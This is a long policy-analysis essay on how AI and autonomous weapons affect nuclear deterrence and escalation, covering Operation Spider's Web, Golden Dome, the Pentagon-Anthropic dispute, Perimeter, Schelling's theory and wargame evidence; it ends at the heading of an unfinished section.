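Pilots flew the drones by video link over Russian mobile-phone networks, probably from Ukraine. ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, kept the drones steady when the signal lagged. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost the signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", and that the warhead went off automatically once a drone reached its target. CSIS thinks software trained on old Soviet aircraft in Ukrainian museums probably helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks. But there is no public confirmation that any drone used AI to complete a strike autonomously.

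Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the AI in such drones is often a simple algorithm trained on a narrow set of images, and that autopilots have existed for decades. In Spider's Web, AI was useful as a backup in case of jamming, a common defence against small drones. The operation succeeded mostly because of the smugglers and 18 months of planning, and Ukraine could probably have destroyed many of the same aircraft without AI.

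Ukraine had attacked Russia's nuclear infrastructure before. SIPRI refers to several strikes with AI-enabled drones on bomber bases and early-warning radar, though it does not explain what the software did in the radar strikes. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a ballistic missile-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Ukraine also targeted a similar radar near Orsk. The damage weakened Russia's nuclear warning, whatever Ukraine intended, as with the Chinese radar in the Taiwan example.

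### Russia's doctrine and its restraint

In November 2024 Russia published a new version of its nuclear doctrine. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists five conditions under which the doctrine allows nuclear use, and two of them could apply to drones. One is an attack on critically important state or military infrastructure, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". The other is reliable data that a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones is crossing the Russian border. SIPRI connects the explicit mention of drones to Russian concern about Ukrainian incursions. The doctrine permits a nuclear response but doesn't require one, and it is unclear whether the military changed its plans.

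Spider's Web did not clearly meet either condition. The drones took off inside Russia, so they never flew across the border. The attack also did little to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that long-range bombers are only 12 to 13 per cent of Russia's nuclear weapons carriers, and considers the losses not critical. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russian bombers don't normally have nuclear weapons on board. Damage to early-warning radars fits the condition about infrastructure better, especially if several radars failed together.

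Russia responded with conventional weapons, launching hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities within a week. Some of its Tu-160 bombers later moved to Ukrainka, a base in the Russian far east, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. This is a mild form of the dispersal the theory predicts. But Kristensen and colleagues saw no indication in 2026 that Russia kept warheads on its shorter-range weapons in normal times. They also report that Russia intended, for the time being, to respect the limits of New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that expired that February.

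This restraint is good evidence against treating the doctrine as a tripwire. It also supports Glaser, since a state with hundreds of missiles could tolerate losing seven long-range bombers. But Russian leaders knew that Ukraine could not follow the raid with a nuclear attack. If American drones had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether the silos and submarines were next. The raid was also over quickly and left most of the force intact. A long campaign against a country with 20 launchers would be a much harder test of restraint, and Russia's response doesn't show how that country would behave.

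### Pakistan, May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 comes closer to that test, but it is not clear what India hit. In a September 2026 editorial, Kimball warned that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack infrastructure related to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball added that India "launched such an attack" in 2025, but the editorial does not name the site or the weapon.

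The best-known version of this claim is that India struck Kirana Hills, a range near the city of Sargodha that outside analysts associate with nuclear storage. Indian Air Marshal A. K. Bharti denied this to reporters on 12 May, and joked that he had not known there was a nuclear installation there. India did say it had struck several air bases, including Sargodha and Nur Khan. Nur Khan is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

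Kimball may have had such places in mind. An air base close to a nuclear headquarters is arguably nuclear-related, although India could truthfully say that it was attacking the air base. The role of AI is even less certain, because India probably attacked the bases mainly with cruise missiles and other guided weapons, which don't need AI to find a runway. The case is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, but it shows that one nuclear state was willing to bomb targets close to another's nuclear command.

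Pakistan's reaction was also ambiguous. On 10 May its military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the committee that controls nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then said that no meeting was planned. The conflicting statements may have been a deliberate nuclear signal or just confusion. A ceasefire followed the same day, so it is not known how Pakistan would have reacted to another week of such strikes.

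### Golden Dome

Missile defence can also weaken a nuclear deterrent, by destroying missiles after launch. In January 2025, President Trump ordered plans for Golden Dome, a layered missile shield over the United States. The interceptors would be non-nuclear, so pledges about the use of nuclear weapons don't cover them. The order also calls for more ways to defeat missiles before launch, according to *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026). The plan therefore combines missile defence with counterforce.

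The survival model shows why that combination worries an adversary. Suppose again that an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability 0.90, and that each launcher has one missile with one warhead. Now add a shield that stops each launched missile with an invented probability of 0.70. The chance that a given missile never arrives is then 0.97. The chance that none arrives rises from 12 per cent to 54 per cent for 20 launchers, and from almost nothing to 5 per cent for 100. A shield that would fail against a full attack could still stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

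Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They think Golden Dome is dangerous anyway, because rivals will prepare for what it might later be able to do. Russia and China could add warheads, build weapons that fly around the defences, or attack its satellites. In 2018, Putin presented new nuclear delivery systems as a response to the American withdrawal from a treaty that limited missile defences. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent with the missiles, submarines and bombers it already has, though this might take years.

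Officials told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that the shield will complicate an enemy's planning and, together with the threat of retaliation, strengthen deterrence. The current plan is also more limited than the original order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it was giving priority to attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). He puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

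A more limited shield should worry Russia less, but it offers little reassurance to North Korea, because North Korea's arsenal is small and one of the programme's stated priorities is stopping an attack by a state like it. China has to guess whether the United States will stop at this cheaper version.

The pressure to automate is greatest for interceptors in orbit, which would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. This phase typically lasts about 170 seconds for a solid-fuel intercontinental missile, according to *The "Golden Dome"*, a presentation to the American Physical Society. If sensors needed 60 seconds to confirm a launch and the interceptor needed 90 to reach the missile, people would have 20 seconds to decide whether to fire. A specialist quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) was more worried about getting a government decision in time than about delays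 in transmitting data.

In August 2026, Guetlein said he wants operators to be able to choose the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a battle speeds up, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. Lamb and Grego think a boost-phase defence would make crises faster and more prone to mistakes. For example, it might shoot down a satellite launch or a missile test because it had to fire before it was clear where the rocket was going. That danger is still hypothetical, because the orbital interceptors are no longer certain to be part of the programme, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports, and flight tests are not due until 2027.

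### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

Missile defence also came up in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would still refuse if its models could help stop missiles heading for the United States.

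*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025 and describes the missiles as hypersonic. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates it to January and describes an intercontinental missile. According to officials, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed missile defence.

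Michael's later account supports Anthropic on the main point. The Republic reports that in a March 2026 podcast, he described a case in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and said Anthropic had offered an exception for it. He objected to negotiating exceptions one at a time because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. By the time of the podcast, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defence work.

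The two sides therefore disagreed about autonomous weapons in general but not about automated missile defence. Michael called an automated interception low-risk because it would take place in space, against an object that was attacking the United States. This is a fair point about the immediate danger to people, and a mistaken interception would do less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. But it leaves out the effect on a country whose deterrent depends on its missiles getting through. It is also unclear what a language model could do in an interception that ordinary fire-control software could not.

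During the dispute, a senior defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon still required a human in the loop for "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". That requirement is narrower than the 2022 commitment. Neither covers interceptors, but the Shenzhen understanding might. If it requires people to take part in any military decision that AI makes, Guetlein's "fully automated" setting would violate it. If it only requires a person to be involved in launching a major operation, having someone switch the system on would probably be enough.

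## How an adversary misreads whether a human or a machine acted

Golden Dome's interceptor crews may one day be able to choose how much of the work to automate. A Russian officer watching an interceptor take off would see the same rocket on the same path whether a general had approved the launch or software had fired it automatically. In a crisis, the officer's government may badly want to know which it was, because an order from an American leader is much stronger evidence of what the United States will do next than a software fault is.

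### Why control is hard to see

Satellites can count launchers and photograph the guns on a ship, but the amount of human control is often just a setting they can't see. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, gives the example of a warship's close-in gun, such as the Phalanx, which the crew can turn to "automatic". The barrels and the radar look the same in either mode. Uncrewed boats could leave port under orders to ask permission before every shot, and an overnight software update could remove that requirement without anyone outside the fleet seeing a difference.

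A drone can also switch between human and AI control during a flight. Ukraine says drones in Operation Spider's Web switched to AI after losing their signal. A Russian investigator who found a camera, a radio and a processor in the wreckage could not have told from these parts whether a human or AI was in control at the end.

Observers get some clues from timing and radio signals. A ship that fires half a second after a missile appears is almost certainly firing automatically. But a pause of a minute proves little, because engineers can program a delay. A drone that exchanges radio signals with its base may have a remote pilot, or it may only be sending back video.

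Even a government using AI may not know how much control its officers have, because overloaded officers may approve whatever the software suggests. Ford, a former senior American arms control official, cites a press report that Maven lets an operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At 80 an hour, the operator has 45 seconds for each target. Ford can't tell from outside whether this is a problem, and allows that the software may simply make people better at the job. But a government could assure its rival in good faith that people approve every strike, and be wrong about how much control that gives them.

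Militaries have good reasons to keep secret whether a weapon is set to automatic or manual. An enemy who knew that a ship's gun was on automatic could send decoys to draw its fire, and one who knew it was on manual could try to attack faster than the crew could react. Foreign leaders therefore mostly have to guess, and they can guess wrong about a particular incident or about how the other side runs its forces in general.

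### Misreading an incident

An adversary can mistake a machine's error for a leader's order. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, the strategy scholar James Johnson (2025) imagines a war over Taiwan in which the AI on an American warship mistakes a swarm of Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and opens fire. Chinese software classifies this as deliberate escalation and recommends a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before people have understood what happened. The ending is far-fetched, because China would have to let software order nuclear use. But a Chinese leader in full control of the weapons could also mistake the ship's error for deliberate escalation, only more slowly.

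Leaders seem prone to misreading who was behind an act. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, points to their known tendency to see adversaries as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. The Cuban missile crisis offers an example without AI. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The American president had little chance of working out that afternoon why it had happened. Fyodor Burlatsky, a former adviser to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, knew that Khrushchev had ordered the military not to provoke the Americans, yet he still called the incident a riddle 25 years later, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky, 1987* (1987).

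Mistaking a machine's error for a human order escalates a crisis. The victim retaliates against a government that thinks it has done nothing, and that government sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

An adversary can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an attack that a leader ordered as a malfunction. For example, a government might want to disable its enemy's coastal warning radars one at a time. It crashes a patrol drone into the first, and the victim concludes that the drone's navigation failed. Four days later the government hits a second radar the same way, and then a third.

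Mistaking a deliberate attack for a malfunction calms the crisis at first, since nobody retaliates. But the attacker may take the lack of response as permission to continue, and by the time the victim understands, it has fewer radars and less time to respond. Its leaders may then overreact to the next incident, even if that one really is a malfunction. Still, it is usually better to suspect the equipment, because faults are much more common than real attacks. In 1983, Petrov correctly attributed a warning of a missile attack to faulty equipment.

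### Misreading how the other side runs its forces

A government may believe that its rival's nuclear forces are automated when people control them. Suppose the United States is at war with Russia, and American planners think that the Perimeter system will fire by itself if it loses contact with Moscow, when officers in a bunker would actually have to decide.

This mistaken belief is probably stabilising early in a war and dangerous late in one. It gives the planners a strong reason to leave Russian command sites alone. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly warns states against blinding a rival so thoroughly that they trigger a "dead hand", the popular name for Perimeter. But if the planners come to think Perimeter is about to trigger a launch anyway, they may see no point in talking to Russian leaders and may want to destroy as many missiles as possible first.

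A government may also wrongly believe that conventional units are under close human control. For example, an American captain who has often made Chinese patrol boats turn away by sailing close to them might try the same with boats that have no crews. The captain might assume that an operator on shore is watching and will hold fire, when in fact the boats have lost their link to the operator and will fire under a self-defence rule that treats any warship within 500 metres as an attacker.

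Here the mistake escalates the crisis by encouraging the captain to take a risk. It also makes the next mistake more likely, because the captain's superiors believe in close control too and so conclude that Beijing ordered the attack. Such encounters may become more common, because sending or sinking an uncrewed vessel feels less confrontational than sending or sinking a crewed one, as a *Time* article quoted by Ford points out.

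### What one destroyed radar is evidence of

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much new evidence should change a belief. For a strike on a radar, it combines three estimates: how likely an ordered attack seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely an ordered attack would be to hit this radar, and how likely a machine acting on its own would be to hit it if no attack had been ordered. The numbers in this example are invented.

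Suppose the prior chance of an ordered attack is 2 per cent, an ordered attack would hit the radar half the time, and the observer thinks that a stray machine strike would hit it 1 per cent of the time when there is no ordered attack. Now imagine 10,000 crises like this one:

1. In 200 of them there is an ordered attack, and it hits the radar in 100.
2. In the other 9,800 there is no ordered attack, but a stray strike hits the radar in 98.
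3. So the radar is hit in 198 crises, and in 100 of those the strike was ordered. That is 51 per cent.

In symbols, with A for an ordered attack and H for a hit on the radar:

P(A given H) = P(H given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(H given A) × P(A) + P(H given no A) × P(no A)]

= 0.5 × 0.02 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) = 0.51

The answer depends heavily on how error-prone the observer thinks the other side's machines are. The table also gives the answer for an observer who already thought an attack was ten times as likely.

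| Believed chance of a stray strike on the radar | Chance that the strike was ordered, with a prior of 2% | The same, with a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 56% |
| 1% | 51% | 93% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% |

A prior of 20 per cent would be extreme in peacetime but perhaps not in a bad crisis. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), senior members of the Soviet intelligence services, military and Politburo feared to varying degrees in 1983 that the West would use a NATO exercise as cover for a first strike. An observer with a prior that high would be unlikely to blame machine error, even if the rival's machines were very unreliable. Each side's prior can also raise the other's. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small chance of attack might grow as each side responds to the other's fear.

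The table implies that when engineers make autonomous weapons more reliable, stray strikes become rarer but each one looks more deliberate. Suppose a leader initially puts the chance of an ordered attack at 2 per cent, and retaliates whenever one seems more likely than not. If the leader thinks stray strikes happen 10 per cent of the time, the loss of a single radar will never lead to retaliation, but if the leader thinks they happen 0.1 per cent of the time, every stray strike will.

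The worst case is a rival who thinks the machines are much more reliable than they are. If stray strikes hit the radar 10 per cent of the time but the observer believes the figure is 0.1 per cent, the observer will be 91 per cent sure after each hit that someone ordered it, and will be wrong about 91 per cent of the time. This may already be a problem between the United States and China. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Analysts who overestimate these weapons will probably also underestimate how often they go wrong.

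The loss of a second radar should usually settle whether an attack was ordered, but it may not when software guides the drones. Suppose an ordered attack would hit both radars or neither. If stray strikes are independent, with a chance of 1 per cent each, they would destroy both radars only once in 10,000 times, and the second loss raises the chance that the attack was ordered from 51 to 99 per cent. But if one faulty update guides every drone in the fleet, a fault that causes a strike on one radar will cause a strike on the other, and the figure stays at 51 per cent. An observer used to human error, which rarely repeats across a whole fleet in one hour, could easily mistake the two strikes for an ordered attack.

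This calculation leaves out several possibilities. An ordered attack on a radar need not be the start of a nuclear attack. In the Taiwan example, the Americans only wanted to suppress air defences. The attacker could also be a local commander acting without orders, or a third party that wants the two sides to fight. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, recalls that in 2016 a website made up an Israeli nuclear threat, and Pakistan's defence minister responded by pointing out that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too.

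### Reasons to mislead

A government whose weapon hits something it shouldn't can try to avoid retaliation by blaming the machine, whether or not the machine was at fault. When an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, India blamed a technical malfunction. That August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure, so its first explanation was at best incomplete.

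Blaming a malfunction is weak evidence of innocence, because guilty and innocent governments both have reason to do it. In the earlier example, the radar was hit in 198 crises. If 80 per cent of the governments that ordered the strike blame a malfunction, and 95 per cent of those that did not order it do the same, then 80 of the excuses are false and 93 are true. Hearing the excuse lowers the probability that the strike was ordered only from 51 to 46 per cent.

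Blaming a machine can still be useful to both governments. Johnson (2023) argues that when the cause of a crisis lies outside the participants, the crisis becomes less of a test of wills, and either side can back down with less damage to its reputation. The victim may therefore accept the excuse even if it suspects a lie. But a government that expects its rival to accept the excuse may be more willing to attack.

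In calmer times governments have the opposite incentive, to reassure others by claiming tight human control. The claim is easy to make and outsiders can't check it. But if a government has spent years telling its rival that people approve every strike, the rival will put the chance of a stray strike near zero, which is the bottom row of the table. If one of the government's drones then malfunctions, the rival will have good reason not to believe the government when it says so.

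A state also has a reason to exaggerate its automation. A president may not want to carry out a suicidal threat when the time comes, so the threat may be easier to believe if it seems to depend on a machine, which has no such reluctance.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. He starts from the problem that nuclear retaliation would be terrible for the country that carried it out as well as for its enemy. If the United States threatens all-out war over a small act of aggression, the Soviet Union can reasonably doubt that an American president would choose it. Saying that the United States *might* start a war is usually even weaker, because the United States is then admitting that the president could still decide against it.

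Schelling's way out is a threat whose outcome is partly beyond the threatener's control:

1. In a crisis or a limited war, an all-out war can start without anyone choosing it, through a false alarm, panic, mechanical failure or a misunderstanding.
2. Both sides know this, and know that neither can remove the risk completely.
3. So a state can threaten its enemy by taking a step that raises the risk for both of them, such as sending an armoured column to Berlin.
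4. The enemy can believe this threat without believing that the state would ever choose all-out war.

Schelling compares this to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone, but one who starts rocking the boat may get his way. He sees the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where nobody knows exactly when they will start to slide.

The purest form of the threat is an imaginary "little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. Its owner sets it running, shows the Russians that nobody can stop it, and tells them that it will spin once a day until they meet the owner's demands, with a small, known chance of starting total war on each spin. The chance has to be small because the Russians need time to comply. At 1 per cent a week, a figure Schelling uses for a similar threat, the cumulative risk is about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41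 per cent after a year. Surviving the first few weeks would not show that the box was harmless.

In a footnote, Schelling adds that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic it is, because the enemy has less reason to test the owner's nerve. This is the best argument for automation as a bargaining tool, and it would apply to conventional forces too. For example, a government could fill a disputed strait with autonomous boats and announce that they will fire on anything that crosses a line.

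The argument depends on the rival being able to verify the automation. In Schelling's example, the box's owner has to show that it works and has no off switch. A modern military could show its boats to foreign inspectors and change the boats' instructions later that day, and the rival knows this. It may therefore treat the announcement as a bluff and sail across the line. If the boats really are automatic, crossing the line starts the war that the automation was meant to prevent.

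Johnson (2023) accepts that an automatic threat would be more credible to a calculating opponent, but thinks the dangers outweigh any bargaining advantage. An attacker could hack the system or feed it false data, and once it was running no leader could respond to an offer of peace. Johnson also questions whether automation is needed, because people often want revenge even when it gains them nothing, so an enemy already has some reason to expect a human leader to retaliate. Survey researchers have since tested whether automated nuclear threats are more credible.

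### Perimeter, a deterrent nobody knew about

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine and kept it secret. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how Perimeter worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and checked key details with American officials:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlock the missiles. This switches the station on and allows it to act alone.
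2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order and sends it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting the order. The nuclear missiles below take off without any action by their crews.

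On 13 November 1984, in an exercise of the whole system, the Soviet Union launched a missile that relayed the launch order to a second missile, which took off 40 minutes after the first. American intelligence tracked both launches, which looked like an ordinary test, but did not recognize that no crew had fired the second missile.

Experts still disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was totally automated. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Cold War arms race, told ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the officers in the bunker were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply, although some people think they would have simply followed orders. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic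 Intelligence Failure*, found that insiders disagreed even about whether an automatic trigger existed. One Soviet general said that the military had considered it too dangerous and stopped work on it, while several other officials said that it was in place, for use only in crises. Since Soviet insiders disagreed, a foreign analyst at the time had little chance of knowing how automatic the system was.

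Because Perimeter was secret, it could not deter an American leader who hoped to prevent retaliation by destroying Moscow. The journalist Nicholas Thompson told KPBS (2009) that George Shultz, the secretary of state when the system went into service, knew nothing about it. When Thompson's account appeared, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) compared Perimeter to the doomsday machine in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the Soviets also make the mistake of keeping secret.

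But Perimeter may have been meant mainly to restrain Soviet leaders rather than to deter the Americans. A leader with ten minutes to judge a doubtful radar warning could wait if he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death. Thompson gives this purpose as one reason for the secrecy, and Hoffman agrees that the aim was to take pressure off the leaders. Thompson's other two reasons are that the Soviets hid almost everything, even from their own arms negotiators, and that a system the Americans knew about would be easier to trick or destroy. If restraint was the main purpose, Perimeter could serve it even though secrecy kept the system from deterring the Americans. Thompson thinks that the system made the world safer overall.

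Secrecy also created a danger that Soviet leaders may not have considered. According to Ford, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet communications networks and injecting false signals into them. A successful attack might have cut off the general staff, one of the two conditions Perimeter checked for. The attack alone could not have launched the missiles, because the instruments also had to detect nuclear explosions. But after even a limited nuclear strike near the station, American jamming might have met the remaining condition, and the Americans would not have known that it existed.

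The Soviets could have misjudged the United States too. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation under similar conditions. A Soviet planner who thought that killing the president would prevent a response would have been wrong, although the American backup was human.

### Johnson's account of inadvertent escalation

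Johnson's 2021 article places these misreadings within a wider theory of inadvertent escalation, examining how AI affects three causes identified by the political scientist Barry Posen.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. A country might buy AI-guided missiles to defend its coast, and its neighbour might see them as a threat to its own nuclear launchers. If the neighbour responds with threats, the first country may not realise that it provoked them. Each side then thinks the other is more likely to be hostile.

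Adversaries may also misread each other because of the fog of war, the confusion and missing information of any conflict. Johnson expects AI to make this worse by giving leaders more information than they can check, some of it fake. A third party could spread a false report that missiles had left their garrison. In 2019, after a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir, doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and increased the pressure for retaliation against Pakistan.

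The last is offensive military doctrine. AI gives conventional forces new ways to strike launchers and command systems, and rivals don't agree on how serious such strikes are. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson thinks AI adds new rungs and shortcuts, so two governments may believe they are on different rungs. An attacker might see a cyberattack on a command network as a low rung, while the victim sees it as one just below nuclear war. The victim may also be willing to gamble, because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

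In this account, AI matters mostly because of what leaders believe about it, as it does in the search for mobile launchers. In a related argument about Russia, Zatsepina (2026) says that nuclear powers with different ideas of deterrence are more likely to misread each other once AI is involved.

Ford thinks software can probably be very good at choosing targets that win battles, but doubts that anyone could train it to be as good at managing another leader's fears.

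The main weakness of Johnson's theory is the lack of evidence. Johnson (2023) acknowledges that the arguments are mostly deductive because there are so few nuclear crises to study. CSIS complained that claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames, and often ignored the possibility that better information would reduce tension. The theory also includes so many causes, from social media to civil-military relations, that it would be hard to find a crisis that didn't fit it. It is most useful as a list of things that could go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often they would happen.

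### Whether leaders care who pressed the button

A sceptic could say that whether a person or a program fired the weapon matters less than it seems, because leaders respond to the damage and to their own interests. States have also long claimed that their deliberate acts were accidents, and their victims have often pretended to believe them.

The sceptic has a lot of historical support. In two crises, the United States chose restraint without needing to know who had given the order to attack. In December 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* in China. Japan said that its pilots had made a mistake. Many American officials doubted this, but the United States accepted an apology and compensation because it did not want a war. In 1962 Kennedy had a plan to bomb the missile site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but when they did, he waited.

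In 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with 29 experienced national security professionals. Whether players knew how much AI a fictional nuclear rival was using made no statistically significant difference to how they first responded. Players mostly saw the crisis as a contest between human leaders. With so few players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. Those who did not know how much AI the rival was using worried about it and wanted more diplomacy, and CSIS concluded that such gaps in intelligence make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

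The objection works well for a gunboat or a spy plane, where the loss is limited and the victim can tolerate being wrong about the cause, but less well when the loss affects a country's ability to detect or survive a nuclear attack. Losing one radar does little damage, but leaders fear the next strike. There may not be another if a machine fired in error, but if someone ordered the strike, the other radars may be gone within the hour, along with the option to launch on warning. Even a leader who looks only at interests will want to know who fired, because that affects how to protect them.

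States have long passed off deliberate attacks as accidents, which also makes real accidents harder to believe. Kennedy had a night to think about the U-2, and his brother met the Soviet ambassador that night. A leader who has just lost a warning radar, and has a prior of 20 per cent, may have ten minutes to judge an apology that sounds just like the one Japan gave in 1937.

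## What wargames and experiments have found

Governments have almost never had to decide within minutes whether a person or a machine attacked them, so researchers study invented crises. In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders and decide what to do as events unfold. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people slightly different versions of one story and compare their answers. Some researchers now have language models play the leaders.

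### Autonomous forces around Japan

One of the closest tests is a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous weapons and AI systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has retold the moves:

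1. China declares that it will impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that supports Chinese decisions. This does little harm, because the carrier is not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan hold a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. China only watches.
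3. On its AI's instructions, China sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans are baffled, and the blockade fails.
4. China starts unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. A Japanese cargo ship with no crew goes down.
5. The allies send out forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sink a Chinese submarine that does have a crew, which causes the first deaths.
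6. China fires missiles at the allied fleet, which suffers damage and casualties and withdraws. China declares victory. The American players said that if the game had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

Players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, according to RAND. Setting a missile defence to automatic shows an attacker that no hesitant politician can hold it back. It is unclear whether the Chinese players understood the signal. They may have ignored it, or it may have worked, since they then left the fleet alone and put pressure on a port instead. A real Chinese officer would also have had trouble seeing the setting.

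RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's main results. The Japanese retelling gives little sign of this, and its turning points came more slowly. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the one-ship blockade because the plan had come from an AI. China may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk, but those losses led the allies to kill a submarine crew.

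The allies mostly let people make the decisions and sent machines into danger, while China left many decisions to AI and put people in danger. RAND considers the allied arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, because people can step in and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. But it left the allies reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. A government that keeps people in charge may therefore feel that its caution puts it at a disadvantage, which makes the arrangement harder to keep up during a war.

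All this comes from one game, which RAND calls exploratory. Different players might have ignored the blockade or stopped after losing the aircraft. No second group played the same crisis without autonomous weapons, so nobody can say how much of the escalation the machines caused. The conflict also stayed conventional.

### Losing a drone and losing a pilot

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has tested one part of that story, how people respond to losing an uncrewed machine. His *Wargame of Drones* (2022) starts from two incidents in 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

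Many other things could explain the difference between those two responses, so Lin-Greenberg ran the same wargame several times with different national security professionals. In every game, an enemy shot down an American military aircraft, which was randomly assigned to be either a drone or a crewed aircraft. None of the teams that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the theory.

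He expects leaders who lose a drone to show restraint because they see less need to weaken the enemy or protect their reputation, and because they are less angry. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said that nobody had been in it and that this made a big difference.

Drones may also make leaders more willing to start confrontations. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. The overall risk of a wider war depends on the size of these two effects. As a hypothetical example, suppose two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a wider war. The chance of at least one wider war in a year is then 40 per cent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 1 per cent, it would take about 50 incidents a year to reach the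 same total risk.

These games are good evidence that the country attacked cares whether people died. They are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the drones had remote pilots and the players did not have to guess who was in control. The games also dealt with the loss of an ordinary aircraft. An early-warning satellite has no crew either, but a government that lost one in a war would probably be far more alarmed than if it had lost a pilot. I don't expect governments to show the same restraint after losing machines that protect their ability to retaliate.

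### Whether people believe an automatic nuclear threat

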